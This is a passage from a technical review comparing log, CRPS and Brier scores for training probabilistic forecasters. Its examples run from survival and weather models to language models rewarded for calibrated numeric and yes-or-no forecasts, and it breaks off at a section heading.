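*Countdown Regression* (Avati, Duan and colleagues, 2018) found a much larger difference in forecasts of how long patients would live. The main difficulty with such data is censoring. For a patient who was alive at the last hospital visit, the records give only a lower limit on survival time. The log score for this patient is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to surviving past that visit. Avati and colleagues devised a version of the CRPS for such patients that penalises only the probability of death before the visit. They also tried both scores with an upper limit on survival time, assuming that everyone dies by age 120.

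Avati and colleagues trained the same network on the same data under each score. The STARR dataset covers about 3 million patients, of whom only 2.6% have a recorded date of death. MIMIC-III has 51,015 hospital admissions, and survival times are censored for 70.1% of them. The networks output log-normal distributions, in which the logarithm of the survival time follows a normal curve. The researchers divided each distribution's standard deviation by its mean to compare widths across patients with very different life expectancies. They measured calibration by plotting observed frequencies of death against predicted probabilities and fitting a line, whose slope should be 1.

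| Data | Age limit | Relative spread, log score | Relative spread, CRPS | Calibration slope, log score | Calibration slope, CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STARR | none | 18.42 | 0.332 | 1.125 | 1.003 |
| STARR | 120 | 0.911 | 0.301 | 1.139 | 0.959 |
| MIMIC-III | none | 2.218 | 1.797 | 0.945 | 0.951 |
| MIMIC-III | 120 | 1.763 | 1.647 | 0.933 | 0.938 |

A log-normal distribution with a relative spread of 18.42 is almost useless as a forecast, because the upper end of its 90% interval is about 2,800 times the lower end. At a spread of 0.332, the ratio is about 2.9. Without an age limit, the log-score network for STARR gave patients an average 75% chance of living past 120, compared with 1.5% for the CRPS network.

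Censoring explains much of this. Avati and colleagues point out that the model can improve its score on living patients by moving probability as far into the future as possible. In STARR, these patients far outnumber those who died. The age limit alone cut the log score's relative spread by a factor of 20. The remaining difference between the scores was a factor of three in STARR but only 7% in MIMIC-III, where many more deaths had dates.

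Data from the patients who died probably limit the width of the CRPS network's distributions more than the log-score network's. As in the calculations of Buchweitz and colleagues, the CRPS penalty for excess width grows in proportion to the width, while the log score's penalty grows only with the logarithm of the width for common distributions. When a patient dies after five years, a distribution that stretches over thousands of years therefore receives a far larger penalty under the CRPS than under the log score.

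The CRPS clearly produced narrower distributions in this experiment, but the calibration slopes are weaker evidence about which width was right. To compute them, Avati and colleagues removed censored patients from the comparison at times after their last visit, but kept patients who had died. This tends to overstate how often people die, particularly when 97% of patients have no recorded death.

### How a network's spread shrinks

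A neural network can report a different centre μ and spread σ for every input. For one training example with outcome y, the penalty under the log score is ln σ + (y − μ)²/(2σ²), plus a constant. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, study the two forces involved in training:

pull on the centre = (y − μ)/σ²

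pull on the variance = ((y − μ)² − σ²)/(2σ⁴).

The second formula is negative when the miss is smaller than the spread, so training narrows the distribution. The narrower spread increases the pull on the centre, because σ² is in the denominator. The centre then moves closer to the outcome, which makes the miss smaller, and training narrows the spread again.

This is desirable while the network is learning a real pattern. The misses eventually shrink to the size of the random variation in the data, and a network that can't memorise the outcomes stops there. A larger network can memorise the outcomes, and its spread then becomes too small for new data. Seitzer and colleagues describe overconfident spreads as a known problem of this training method.

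Developers often limit the problem by stopping early. They score the network on a separate validation set during training and keep the version that did best there. Although the log score encourages shrinking on the training data, it can reveal the problem on the validation data, because it heavily penalises too small a spread on outcomes the network hasn't memorised. *Probabilistic Calibration by Design for Neural Network Regression* (2024) uses early stopping and also recalibrates the network's distributions during training. After the same number of passes through the data, the recalibrated networks tended to have better log scores than the others on both the training and validation sets.

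### How a network's spread inflates

The same formulas can make the spread too wide where a pattern is hard to learn. Early in training, the network's errors there are large because its centres are wrong, and the quickest way to improve the log score is to increase σ until it matches the errors. The larger σ shrinks the gradient for the centre, so the network learns the region more slowly. Easy regions get narrower spreads and larger gradients, so they increasingly determine how the shared weights change.

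Seitzer and colleagues showed this with a wave, y = 0.4 sin(2πx), plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. A network trained on squared error found the right centres within 100,000 updates. The same network trained on the log score still hadn't learned part of the wave after 10 million. It reported a wide distribution there, as if the outcomes were unpredictable, although the noise was the same everywhere. The log score had in effect reweighted the training data, giving points in the unlearned region about a hundredth of the weight they would have had if all points counted equally.

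This failure occurs because the network doesn't reach the log score's optimum in a reasonable time, not because the optimum itself is a bad fit. A flat line through the middle of the wave has a typical error of about 0.28, so replacing it with the correct curve would reduce the needed spread by a factor of 28 and improve the log score by about 3.3 nats per example.

This problem should be smaller under the CRPS, whose pull on the centre is 2Φ(z) − 1, where z is the miss divided by the spread σ. If the spread matches the misses, this pull doesn't weaken as the spread grows. The table compares the pulls from a miss of one standard deviation in an easy region and a hard one. It also includes Seitzer and colleagues' modified log score, which multiplies each example's influence on training by a power of its spread, in this case σ itself.

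| Training objective | Pull in an easy region (σ = 0.01) | Pull in a hard region (σ = 0.28) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| Log score | 100 | 3.6 |
| Log score with each example weighted by σ | 1 | 1 |
| CRPS | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The log score gives more weight to easy examples, while squared error gives more weight to hard ones. The weighted log score and the CRPS weight both equally, but under the CRPS the gradient with respect to the predicted mean can never exceed 1 in size.

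The version weighted by σ generally worked best in Seitzer and colleagues' experiments. In a simulated robot task, where the network predicted how an object would move, it cut the typical error from 0.00163 to 0.00096 and raised the average log score from 18.7 to 24.7. In a simpler task with a sliding object, it cut the error by two-thirds. Training with the ordinary log score had neglected the examples that mattered most in that task because they captured physical interactions. But when the task was to estimate depth from photographs, the weighting slightly reduced the typical error and worsened the average log score from −4.5 to −7.5.

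Using a heavier-tailed distribution sometimes helped more than changing the weighting of the log score. With a Student's t, the average log score on the robot task rose to 30.4, although the typical error was larger than with the weighted log score. Seitzer and colleagues suggest that the Student's t does well because it allows for uncertainty about the spread. In the temperature results, changing the family of distributions also mattered more than changing the score.

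### Calibration on 57 datasets

The wave is an artificial example, so it doesn't show how common miscalibration is in practice. In *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression*, Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023) tested networks on 57 standard datasets of 135 to 50,000 examples. Some networks reported mixtures of normal distributions, which can take many more shapes than a single normal curve. They trained one version of these on the log score and another on the CRPS, and used a validation set to decide when to stop training. They also trained a network that reports quantiles, using a loss that closely approximates the CRPS.

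Dheur and Ben Taieb measured calibration by comparing the share of outcomes below each predicted quantile with the share that should have been there, and averaging the absolute gaps. The networks trained on the log score had high average calibration errors on many datasets. After correcting for running 57 tests, they rejected perfect calibration for 11 of the datasets. A flexible distribution and a proper score therefore don't guarantee calibration when data are limited. Because the gaps are absolute, forecasts that are too wide can have the same calibration error as forecasts that are too narrow or off-centre. The error alone therefore doesn't show whether the log score made the forecasts wider or narrower.

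Developers can also correct the width after training. Dheur and Ben Taieb set aside 15% of each dataset for this purpose. If 20% of the outcomes in the reserved data fall below the network's 10% quantiles, quantile recalibration relabels those quantiles as 20% quantiles. It does the same at every level, which widens distributions that were too narrow and narrows those that were too wide. Corrections made after training gave the best calibration in the study, but adding a calibration penalty during training offered a better compromise between calibration and sharpness.

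Recalibration makes the choice of training score less important for average coverage. But it applies the same correction to all inputs, so a network whose spreads are too narrow in easy regions and too wide in hard ones can have the right coverage on average and the wrong coverage in both.

### Training for calibrated tails

Average calibration can also hide errors in forecasts of extreme events. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) call forecasts tail calibrated above a threshold if outcomes exceed it as often as the forecasts predict and the forecasts give the right distribution for how far those outcomes exceed it.

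A proper score doesn't ensure calibration, either overall or in the tail, if the available distributions are all wrong. Wessel and colleagues show this with a simulation in which a model can only mix two imperfect forecasts. The first is calibrated only overall, and the second only in the tail. The mixture with the best log score puts 72% of the weight on the first forecast. Its average penalty is 1.52 nats, compared with 1.53 and 1.58 for the two forecasts alone, but it is calibrated neither overall nor in the tail.

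Their main experiment uses wind speeds at 124 British weather stations, forecast 72 hours ahead. They trained models on data from April 2019 to December 2020 and tested them on the following 15 months. Speeds above 12.5 metres per second, roughly the highest 2.5%, counted as extreme. They compared three kinds of model:

- a linear model that reports a normal distribution cut off at zero
- a neural network that reports the same kind of distribution
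- a generative network that produces 250 simulated wind speeds and isn't tied to any family of distributions.

They first trained each model on the CRPS alone. The linear model was well calibrated overall, but its upper tail was too light. They trained each network 100 times from different random starting points, and the resulting networks had almost the same CRPS and overall calibration but very different tail calibration. All 100 generative networks were miscalibrated in the tail, so a more flexible distribution didn't solve the problem. The CRPS barely changes with the quality of the tail, so much of what the networks learned about extremes depended on chance.

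Wessel and colleagues then tried two additions to the CRPS. One was a direct penalty for tail miscalibration. The other was a second CRPS that counts only thresholds above 12.5 metres per second. With the weight they used for their main comparisons, adding this second CRPS is equivalent to counting those thresholds six times and all others once, and the combined score is still proper. The table shows how the average results for the two networks changed relative to training on the CRPS alone.

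| Model | Addition to the CRPS | Tail calibration | Overall calibration | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | tail penalty | 65% better | 187% worse | 4.77% worse |
| Linear | extra CRPS for extremes | 45% better | 14% worse | 0.09% worse |
| Neural network | tail penalty | 2% better | 16% worse | 0.12% worse |
| Neural network | extra CRPS for extremes | 49% better | 10% better | 0.11% worse |
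| Generative network | tail penalty | 57% better | 42% worse | 0.98% worse |
| Generative network | extra CRPS for extremes | 49% better | 1% better | 0.15% worse |

The 187% figure makes the increase in error look worse than it is, because the linear model's overall calibration error was small to begin with. In absolute terms, the improvement in the tail was larger than the worsening elsewhere. The linear model can't lengthen its upper tail without changing the rest of the curve, so the tail penalty made its distributions slightly too wide overall.

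The extra CRPS for extremes looks like the better choice for the networks, since it improved their tails by about half with almost no loss elsewhere. Penalising overall miscalibration instead was less reliable. It improved the neural network's overall calibration by 41% but made its tail calibration 59% worse. All of these models started from the CRPS, so the experiment doesn't show whether the log score, which is more sensitive to the tails, would have produced better forecasts of strong winds.

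### Global weather models trained on the CRPS

Developers now train global weather models on the CRPS too. One is AIFS-CRPS, published in 2026, which produces a set of possible forecasts called an ensemble. In *Reinforcement-Aligned Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Discrete Tokens*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the CRPS to improve WeatherCraft, a model they had already trained under a log score. WeatherCraft translates each day's weather into about 38,000 discrete codes and predicts the next day's codes from the previous two days. Drawing codes at random from the predicted probabilities produces one possible forecast, and repeating the draw produces an ensemble.

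After the first stage of training, Li and colleagues tuned the model on the CRPS of one-day forecasts and then of two-day forecasts. They tested it on 1,081 starting dates between 2020 and 2022, with eight forecasts in each ensemble. The tuning improved the CRPS by 3.0% one day ahead, 5.6% five days ahead and 2.2% fifteen days ahead. It also reduced the error of the ensemble's average by 0.5%, 2.8% and 1.0% at the same three ranges.

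Better central estimates therefore probably account for part of the improvement, and better widths or shapes for the rest. It is unclear from the scores whether the ensembles became wider or narrower, because correcting an ensemble that is too narrow or too wide improves the CRPS. The comparison also isolates the effect of the score less well than fitting one model twice from scratch would, because the tuned model had more than 1,000 extra updates, some of which trained it to continue from its own forecasts instead of from observed weather.

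The width of such an ensemble also depends on how the developers calculate the CRPS. Li and colleagues generated two independent forecasts, X₁ and X₂, for each training example and used

fair CRPS = ½( |X₁ − x| + |X₂ − x| − |X₁ − X₂| ).

This score is zero, the best possible on a single example, if the outcome lies between the two forecasts. If both forecasts are on the same side of the outcome, the score is the distance from the outcome to the nearer one. Both forecasts will often fall on the same side if the pair is too narrow, while a pair that is too wide will straddle the outcome more often, but the nearer forecast can be far away when it doesn't. For independent draws from a normal distribution with the right centre, these effects balance exactly at the right width.

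The ordinary CRPS of a two-member ensemble subtracts a quarter of |X₁ − X₂| instead of half, because it treats the two forecasts as the whole distribution and not as a sample from it. It therefore rewards spread less. In the normal case, a model trained on this version would do best by reporting only 38% of the true standard deviation with two forecasts per example, and 79% with eight. Training on this version could therefore produce ensembles that are much too narrow, for a reason unrelated to the data or to how the score treats outliers.

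### Why the log score widens some fits and narrows others

Fitting a normal distribution under the log score sets its variance to the average squared error among training examples that the model treats alike. The distribution will be too narrow if those errors are smaller than the errors on new data, and too wide if they are larger.

The temperature models had six coefficients for the normal distribution and, on average, almost 1,900 forecasts and outcomes per regression. They couldn't memorise their training data, so their training errors were close in size to their later errors. The remaining problem was the shape of the normal curve, because occasional large errors raised the average squared error and the curve could accommodate them only by becoming wider everywhere. The CRPS gave those errors less influence than the log score did and produced a narrower curve.

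A large network that memorises a few hundred examples can instead predict too small a spread. The same network can predict too large a spread for other inputs, where it has failed to learn the pattern and its errors exceed the random variation in the data. Someone who knew the pattern would predict a smaller spread there, but the larger one may match the network's own errors.

A log-score fit can be wider than a CRPS fit and still be too narrow for new data. Suppose a network's errors on new data have a standard deviation of 1, but it has memorised enough of its 30 training examples to halve its errors on 29 of them. The last example is an outlier that it misses by 5. If the network reports one spread for all inputs, fitting it under the log score gives a spread of 1.04, and fitting it under the CRPS gives 0.54. On new data without outliers, the 90% intervals cover 91% and 62% of outcomes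 respectively. The log score does well here only because the outlier happens to widen the spread by about as much as memorisation narrows it. Without the outlier, both scores would give a spread of 0.5, and the 90% intervals would cover 59% of outcomes.

The CRPS can give a wider fit than the log score when the model's tails are too heavy instead of too light. For example, when a logistic distribution is fitted to normally distributed outcomes, the best CRPS fit is about 3% wider than the best log-score fit, and their 90% intervals cover about 92% and 91% of outcomes, respectively. The log score's reputation for producing wide distributions comes largely from fitting light-tailed distributions to data with outliers.

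## Language models trained with log, Brier and CRPS rewards

A language model can report its uncertainty about a number by giving an interval, naming a distribution and its parameters, or answering the same question many times so that its answers form a distribution. Developers have begun to train models on such forecasts, using proper scores as rewards. How much this training needs to change the width of a model's intervals depends on how wide they are at the start.

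### Intervals before training

In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) tested small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on FermiEval, a set of estimation questions from school science competitions, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The answers are powers of ten, and the models gave intervals with powers of ten as endpoints. Across the models, stated 99% intervals contained the answer about 65% of the time.

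The models' intervals also barely changed with the stated confidence level. GPT-4o-mini's coverage was 63% at a stated 90% and 64% at a stated 99%. If the model's distribution were normal and correctly centred but too narrow, 63% coverage at the 90% level would imply about 84% at the 99% level. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model reasons from a random slice of its distribution and ignores the rest. If the slice always holds a share β of the probability, an interval stated at level 1 − α covers β(1 − α) of outcomes. With β = 0.65, coverage would be 59%, 62% and 64% at the 90%, 95% and 99% levels, which roughly matches GPT-4o-mini's results. This hypothesis describes behaviour, and the rough match is little evidence of what happens inside the model. When the researchers built intervals from the probabilities that GPT-4o-mini gave to different answers, coverage at those levels rose to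 85%, 89% and 90%, so the model's probabilities contained more uncertainty than the intervals it wrote.

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 larger models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numeric questions drawn from news between September 2025 and January 2026. The models could search about 320,000 earlier articles. No model's intervals contained the true value at least 90% of the time.

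| Test | Model | Stated level | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FermiEval | GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 63% |
| FermiEval | GPT-4o-mini | 95% | 59% |
| FermiEval | GPT-4o-mini | 99% | 64% |
| QuantSightBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 79.1% |
| QuantSightBench | Grok 4 | 90% | 76.4% |
| QuantSightBench | GPT-5.4 | 90% | 75.3% |
| QuantSightBench | Opus 4.6 | 90% | 73.6% |
| QuantSightBench | Sonnet 4.5 | 90% | 68.0% |
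| QuantSightBench | DeepSeek v3.2 | 90% | 61.5% |

If the models' errors were normally distributed and their intervals well centred, the best model would need intervals about 1.3 times as wide to reach 90% coverage, and the worst about 1.9 times. Most models covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of answers above 100,000. GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75% to 68% when the prompt asked for an interval without naming a confidence level. More reasoning raised Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73% but had little effect on GPT-5.1's. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, so current models may be closer to 90%.

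Models can be overconfident about one subject and underconfident about another. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) asked six models for a full probability distribution for each of 178 statistics, such as the average weight of American adults with a particular combination of medical conditions. The models chose normal, log-normal or beta distributions. The best models were overconfident about company finance. Their intervals had to extend three standard deviations either side of the central estimate to cover 80% of the true values, compared with 1.28 for a calibrated normal distribution. They were also overconfident about health statistics, but underconfident about salaries. Changing the system prompt, the amount of reasoning or the way of asking for the distribution made little difference.

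### From a score to a reward

To train a model on a score, a developer has it write a group of answers to the same question, often eight or twelve. Each contains its own reasoning and forecast. The developer scores every forecast once the outcome is known and calculates the group-relative advantage, which is an answer's reward minus the group's average reward:

Aᵢ = S(pᵢ, y) − (1/K) Σⱼ S(pⱼ, y).

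Here K is the number of answers, pᵢ is the forecast in answer i, and y is the outcome. Training then makes the model more likely to write the text of answers with positive advantages and less likely to write the text of answers with negative advantages. This method is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

Subtracting the group's average reward doesn't change which forecast is best. But standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can undo the incentive to forecast honestly. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the division for this reason.

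Suppose an event has a 10% probability, and half the answers in a group give 8% and the other half 12%. Both forecasts are off by two points, so they have the same expected Brier score, and before the division neither has an advantage on average. After the division, every advantage is either +1 or −1. The 8% answers get +1 whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 90% of the time, so their average advantage is +0.8. Training would therefore push the forecasts below the true probability. The log score gives the same result, because the division removes the size of the gains and losses and keeps only which answers scored better.

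The same problem can make predictive distributions too narrow, even though the log score and the CRPS are both proper. Suppose the forecasts in each group are normal, with the right centre and slightly different widths. With the division, training on the log score would push them towards 67% of the true width, where their 90% intervals would cover only 73% of outcomes. Two forecasters reach the same width when each wants only to outscore the other. Training on the CRPS would push the forecasts towards 81% of the true width, where their 90% intervals would cover 82% of outcomes.

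Some developers also penalise a model for moving away from its starting point. This penalty may keep training stable, but it holds the model closer to its original forecasts and any overconfidence in them. Turtel and colleagues omit this penalty too.

### Five proper scores on yes-or-no questions

Without the division, proper scores still train a model differently because they give different weights to errors at different probabilities. If all the answers in a group are close to a probability p, the advantage of answer i is approximately

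Aᵢ ≈ w(p) × (y − p) × (pᵢ − group's average forecast),

where y is 1 for yes and 0 for no. For the Brier score the weight w(p) is always 2. For the log score it is 1/(p(1 − p)), so an error at 5% counts about five times as much as an equally large error at 50%.

Turtel and colleagues tested this choice by training GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with each of five proper scores. Besides the log and Brier scores, they used the spherical score, which divides p, the probability given to the actual answer, by √(p² + (1 − p)²), and two scores from the beta family. Beta(2,8) gives most weight to errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) to errors near 50%. They kept the data, the number of training steps and the other settings the same. For each training question, the model received news summaries from before a cutoff date and wrote eight answers.

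The researchers used 7,076 questions for training and 965 for testing, all about events in the news between July 2024 and January 2026. About 28% of the answers were yes. Each trained model answered every test question five times, and the main results pool all these forecasts. To measure calibration error, the researchers sorted the forecasts into ten bins by probability, compared the average forecast in each bin with how often the events happened, and averaged the absolute differences.

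| Reward | Weight on an error at 5%, relative to 50% | Log score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 5.3 | −0.513 | 0.1653 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 1 | −0.519 | 0.1648 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.41 | −0.527 | 0.1680 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 8.9 | −0.522 | 0.1677 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.00001 | −0.554 | 0.1731 | 0.095 |
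| No training | – | −0.559 | 0.1861 | 0.110 |

Training with each of the five rewards improved on the untrained model. The two rewards that give the most weight to errors at low probabilities produced the lowest calibration errors, and Beta(8,8), which almost ignores those errors, produced the highest. This makes sense because most of the questions resolved to no. The trained models also gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained one. The calibration error doesn't show whether a model's forecasts were too extreme or too cautious.

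The main comparison has only one training run per reward, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Turtel and colleagues therefore trained the log and Brier versions with three random seeds each. The log versions had calibration errors of 0.034, 0.031 and 0.063 (average 0.043), and the Brier versions had 0.073, 0.059 and 0.065 (average 0.066). The difference in averages is about twice its standard error, which is suggestive but not conclusive with so few runs. The Brier reward's small lead on the Brier score disappeared, with averages of 0.1662 for the Brier versions and 0.1651 for the log versions.

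Whether the log reward ranks first for calibration also depends on the evaluation method. Beta(2,8) had a slightly lower calibration error than the log reward with one forecast per question (0.040 compared with 0.042), and it also led narrowly when the researchers took the median of the five forecasts.

The log and Brier rewards differed more clearly in how consistent the forecasts were. Across the three seeds, the log-trained model's forecasts had less random variation than the Brier-trained model's but contained less information about the outcomes. Taking the median of several answers, which reduces random variation, helped the Brier-trained model more. Its log score improved from −0.519 to −0.503, just ahead of the log-trained model's −0.505. The Brier-trained model also wrote more than twice as much text per answer, so the models differed in how much they reasoned as well as in how they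 were rewarded.

Turtel and colleagues clipped every probability to between 0.001 and 0.999 before scoring it, so their experiment didn't test an unlimited penalty. If an event happens after a forecast of 0.01%, the model loses 6.9 nats instead of 9.2. Clipping the probabilities is safer than capping the penalty, which can reward a forecaster for reporting zero. The clipped probabilities of yes and no still add up to 1, so an honest report remains the best one for any belief between 0.1% and 99.9%. Beyond those limits, the reward doesn't train the model to distinguish a probability of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million.

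### Stability and noisy outcomes

The forecasting company Mantic trained the same model on about 10,000 yes-or-no questions and found that training was more stable with the Brier score than with the log score (*Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, Thinking Machines, March 2026). Mantic suggests this may be because the Brier score is bounded, which makes the updates to the model vary less. Like Turtel's group, Mantic didn't divide the advantages by their standard deviation.

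The explanation is plausible for groups that contain an extreme answer. Suppose seven answers give an event a probability of 10%, one gives it 0.0001%, and the event happens. The extreme answer's advantage is −10.1 under the log score and −0.17 under the Brier score. Clipping probabilities at 0.1% would change the log figure to −4.0. Without clipping, one surprising event could therefore have a very large effect on the model's weights.

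But if the answers in a group are close together, changing to the log score multiplies the signal and noise from that question by the same weight, as the formula above shows, so the noise does not grow relative to the signal. The log score does make noise from questions with probabilities near 0 or 1 a larger part of each update. Mantic published no scores for its log-trained models, so the size of this problem is unclear. Turtel and colleagues' results show that a clipped log score can work well with this model.

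Mantic's Brier-trained model also improved on a log-based measure, the baseline score. Its average on questions from a Metaculus tournament rose from 38.6 to 45.8, out of a possible 100.

Training on real events is noisy under any proper score. Suppose a model gives answers close to 12% when the true probability is 10%. The average push towards 10% is a fifteenth of the standard deviation of the push from a single outcome, so the developer would need about 225 similar questions just for the average push to equal its standard error.

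Rewarding the model for matching a probability instead of a single outcome can reduce this noise. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, did this with forecasts of who would win American football games. Rewards based on individual outcomes failed, partly because the outcomes were so noisy and partly because training damaged the model's written reasoning. The researchers instead rewarded the model for matching the share of past teams that had won from a similar position, and kept the training from changing its reasoning. A model with 7 billion parameters then became as well calibrated as the betting market.

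*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) uses prices from the prediction market Polymarket as its targets. The reward is the log score that a forecast would get on average if the market price were the true probability. This removes the noise of single outcomes, but the model learns any errors in the prices.

### A CRPS reward for numbers

All of these experiments used yes-or-no forecasts. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2026) used the CRPS to train models to predict numbers. The model writes one number per answer, and 12 answers to the same question form its predictive distribution. If each answer is rewarded only for being close to the outcome, as with squared error, the best strategy is to give the same number every time.

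To avoid this, the researchers calculate a reward for the whole group, the negative CRPS of its K answers:

R = −(average distance from the answers to the outcome) + ½ (average distance between pairs of answers).

The second average runs over all K² ordered pairs, including each answer paired with itself. Each answer's reward is R minus the value of R without that answer. For example, if the outcome is 5 and the three answers are 3, 4 and 8, the rewards are 0.11 for the 3 and 0.36 for both the 4 and the 8. The 8 has the largest squared error, but it earns the same reward as the 4 because it is the only answer above the outcome.

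Park and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to predict how long GPU programs take to run, how much memory Python programs use, and three properties of molecules. They compared the CRPS reward with a squared-error reward and with ordinary supervised training. Supervised training is a kind of log-score training, because the model's probabilities for successive pieces of text determine a probability for every number it could write, and training raises the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct number.

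After the researchers rescaled every method's variances in the same way, the average error in 90% coverage was 0.03 for the CRPS reward, 0.15 for supervised training and 0.42 for the squared-error reward. Coverage can exceed 0.90 by at most 0.10, so the two larger errors must come at least partly from intervals that covered too few outcomes.

However, these figures don't measure the spread of the model's original answers. For the three molecular properties, the next table compares that spread with the typical (root-mean-square) error of the model's average answer. In a calibrated forecast, the two should be about the same size.

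| Property | Supervised training | Squared-error reward | CRPS reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solubility | 19% | 18% | 29% |
| Energy of dissolving in water | 12% | 7% | 13% |
| Preference for fat over water | 27% | 7% | 16% |

The answers were therefore far too close together under all three methods. The CRPS reward gave a wider spread than the squared-error reward on all five tasks, but a narrower one than supervised training on four. On the memory task, its answers had a spread of 303 bytes but missed by about 29,000 bytes on average. On the running-time task, the CRPS reward led to a worse CRPS than supervised training, because its answers were too concentrated to allow for a few difficult programs. Without the worst 2% of cases, its CRPS was slightly better.

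Another measure indicates that the distributions were too narrow. Training with the CRPS reward on the running-time task increased the share of outcomes that fell between the lowest and highest of a group's 12 answers from 37.7% to 53.6%. If the outcome behaved like a thirteenth draw from the same distribution as the answers, it would fall within that range 11 times out of 13, or 85% of the time.

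Part of the shortfall may arise because the reward uses the ordinary CRPS, which rewards spread too little in small sets of forecasts. For normally distributed outcomes, the spread that maximises this reward is about 85% of the true one. The training also used standard GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation and can shift the best spread again. But neither effect seems large enough to explain a spread that is only 13% to 29% of the typical error. A likelier cause is memorisation, which can also make the spreads of large regression networks too small.

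Park and colleagues also tried replacing the CRPS with a log score in the same reward, which is close to training a language model with a log-density reward on numeric questions. The log version was slightly less accurate on all five tasks. On lipophilicity (preference for fat over water), its typical error was 0.797, compared with 0.776 for the CRPS version. The paper reports only accuracy for the log version, so the log score's effect on width and coverage is unknown. It also doesn't explain how the researchers turned 12 numbers into a density, which would affect the penalty for outcomes far from all of them.

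### Forecasting the speed of GPU programs

In *GPU Forecasters*, Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B two versions of a GPU program and asked how much faster one would run than the other. The model stated its distribution directly, dividing its probability among eight ordered ranges from much slower to much faster. The researchers compared a reward for choosing the right range with the same reward plus either a Brier or a CRPS term. They tested the models on 480 programs.

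| Reward | Calibration error | Change in share of best speedup found |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.441 | – |
| Right range only | 0.410 | −1.29 points |
| Right range plus CRPS | 0.416 | −1.05 points |
| Right range plus Brier | 0.335 | +2.06 points |

Calibration error here compares the probability the model gave to the range it rated most likely with how often that range was right. The last column measures how useful the forecasts were for finding fast programs when the researchers could test only some of the programs.

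The Brier term clearly worked better than the CRPS term. This surprised Khan and colleagues, because only the CRPS takes account of the order of the ranges. The scale of the two terms may explain the result. If two neighbouring ranges are equally likely, stating 50% for each instead of 100% for one gains the model an average of 0.25 from the Brier term but only 0.036 from the CRPS term. Choosing the right range is worth 1 in both cases. The CRPS term may therefore have been too small to have much effect, and multiplying it by seven would have made the comparison fairer.

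Even with the Brier term, the model remained badly calibrated. All three rewards also increased the average distance between the speedup the model rated most likely and the actual speedup. The results show that a proper score can improve a model's confidence in the range it rates most likely, but the paper doesn't report interval widths or coverage, so we can't tell whether the model's distributions became wider.

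### From probabilities to distributions

The results for Brier rewards on yes-or-no questions are most relevant to the CRPS, because the CRPS adds up Brier scores over every possible threshold. But a reward at one threshold does little to constrain the rest of a distribution. Mantic's model, for example, describes a full distribution over when an event will happen, and the reward depends only on the probability that it happens before a given date. The model could get that probability right even if its distribution is much too narrow or too wide.

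The results for log rewards are harder to apply to numeric forecasts, because a model can incur very large penalties more easily with a density than with a probability. If it reports a normal distribution and the answer is ten standard deviations from the mean, the miss adds 50 nats to the penalty. It would lose that much on a yes-or-no question only if it gave the actual answer a probability of about 2 in 10²². Untrained models often report intervals that are too narrow, so the instability that Mantic saw could be worse with log-density rewards.

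The choice of score also affects how clearly a single outcome shows whether a model should widen or narrow its distribution. For yes-or-no questions, every proper score has the same signal-to-noise ratio when a group's answers are close together, but for distributions the ratio depends on the score. The next table gives this ratio for groups of normal forecasts with the right centre and slightly different widths. The ratio is the average push towards the right width, divided by the standard deviation of that push across outcomes. With a higher ratio, the model needs fewer questions to learn whether to widen or narrow its forecasts.

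| Reported spread divided by true spread | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.66 | 1.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 1.46 |

The CRPS gives a clearer training signal than the log score when a model's distributions are too narrow, because a few very large misses dominate the log score's updates. The log score's signal is clearer when the distributions are too wide. In theory, the CRPS is therefore a better reward to start training with for most of the overconfident models in these tests.

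The CRPS depends on units, so a question about car deliveries could influence training far more than one about interest rates. Dividing by the group's standard deviation removes this problem, which is partly why Park and colleagues could use the same settings for all five tasks. But the division also changes which width is best. A developer can instead divide each question's CRPS by a scale fixed in advance, such as the width of the question's range, which keeps the score proper. The log score needs no such correction because changing units doesn't affect the advantages.

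Qin and Andriushchenko propose another reward, the interval score calculated on the logarithms of the numbers. This score is proper and puts large and small quantities on a similar scale, but it works only for positive numbers and grades only the two ends of the interval. Mantic had also begun training on numeric questions by March 2026, but Thinking Machines published no results from that work.

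## What models learn when a withheld or unusable answer earns a fixed reward

Unlike a contest entrant, who usually skips a question on purpose, a language model in training can skip one by accident, for example by reaching its length limit before it states a forecast, or by writing "fairly likely" where the training program expects a number. The program must still assign that answer a reward, so every training run has a default score, even if the developer didn't choose one. Excluding the answer from its group also sets a default, because it has the same effect as giving the answer the average reward of the others, which makes its advantage zero.

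Training makes unreadable answers more likely if they earn a higher reward than the rest of their group. This doesn't require any reasoning about the advantage of skipping.

### One unreadable answer in a group of four

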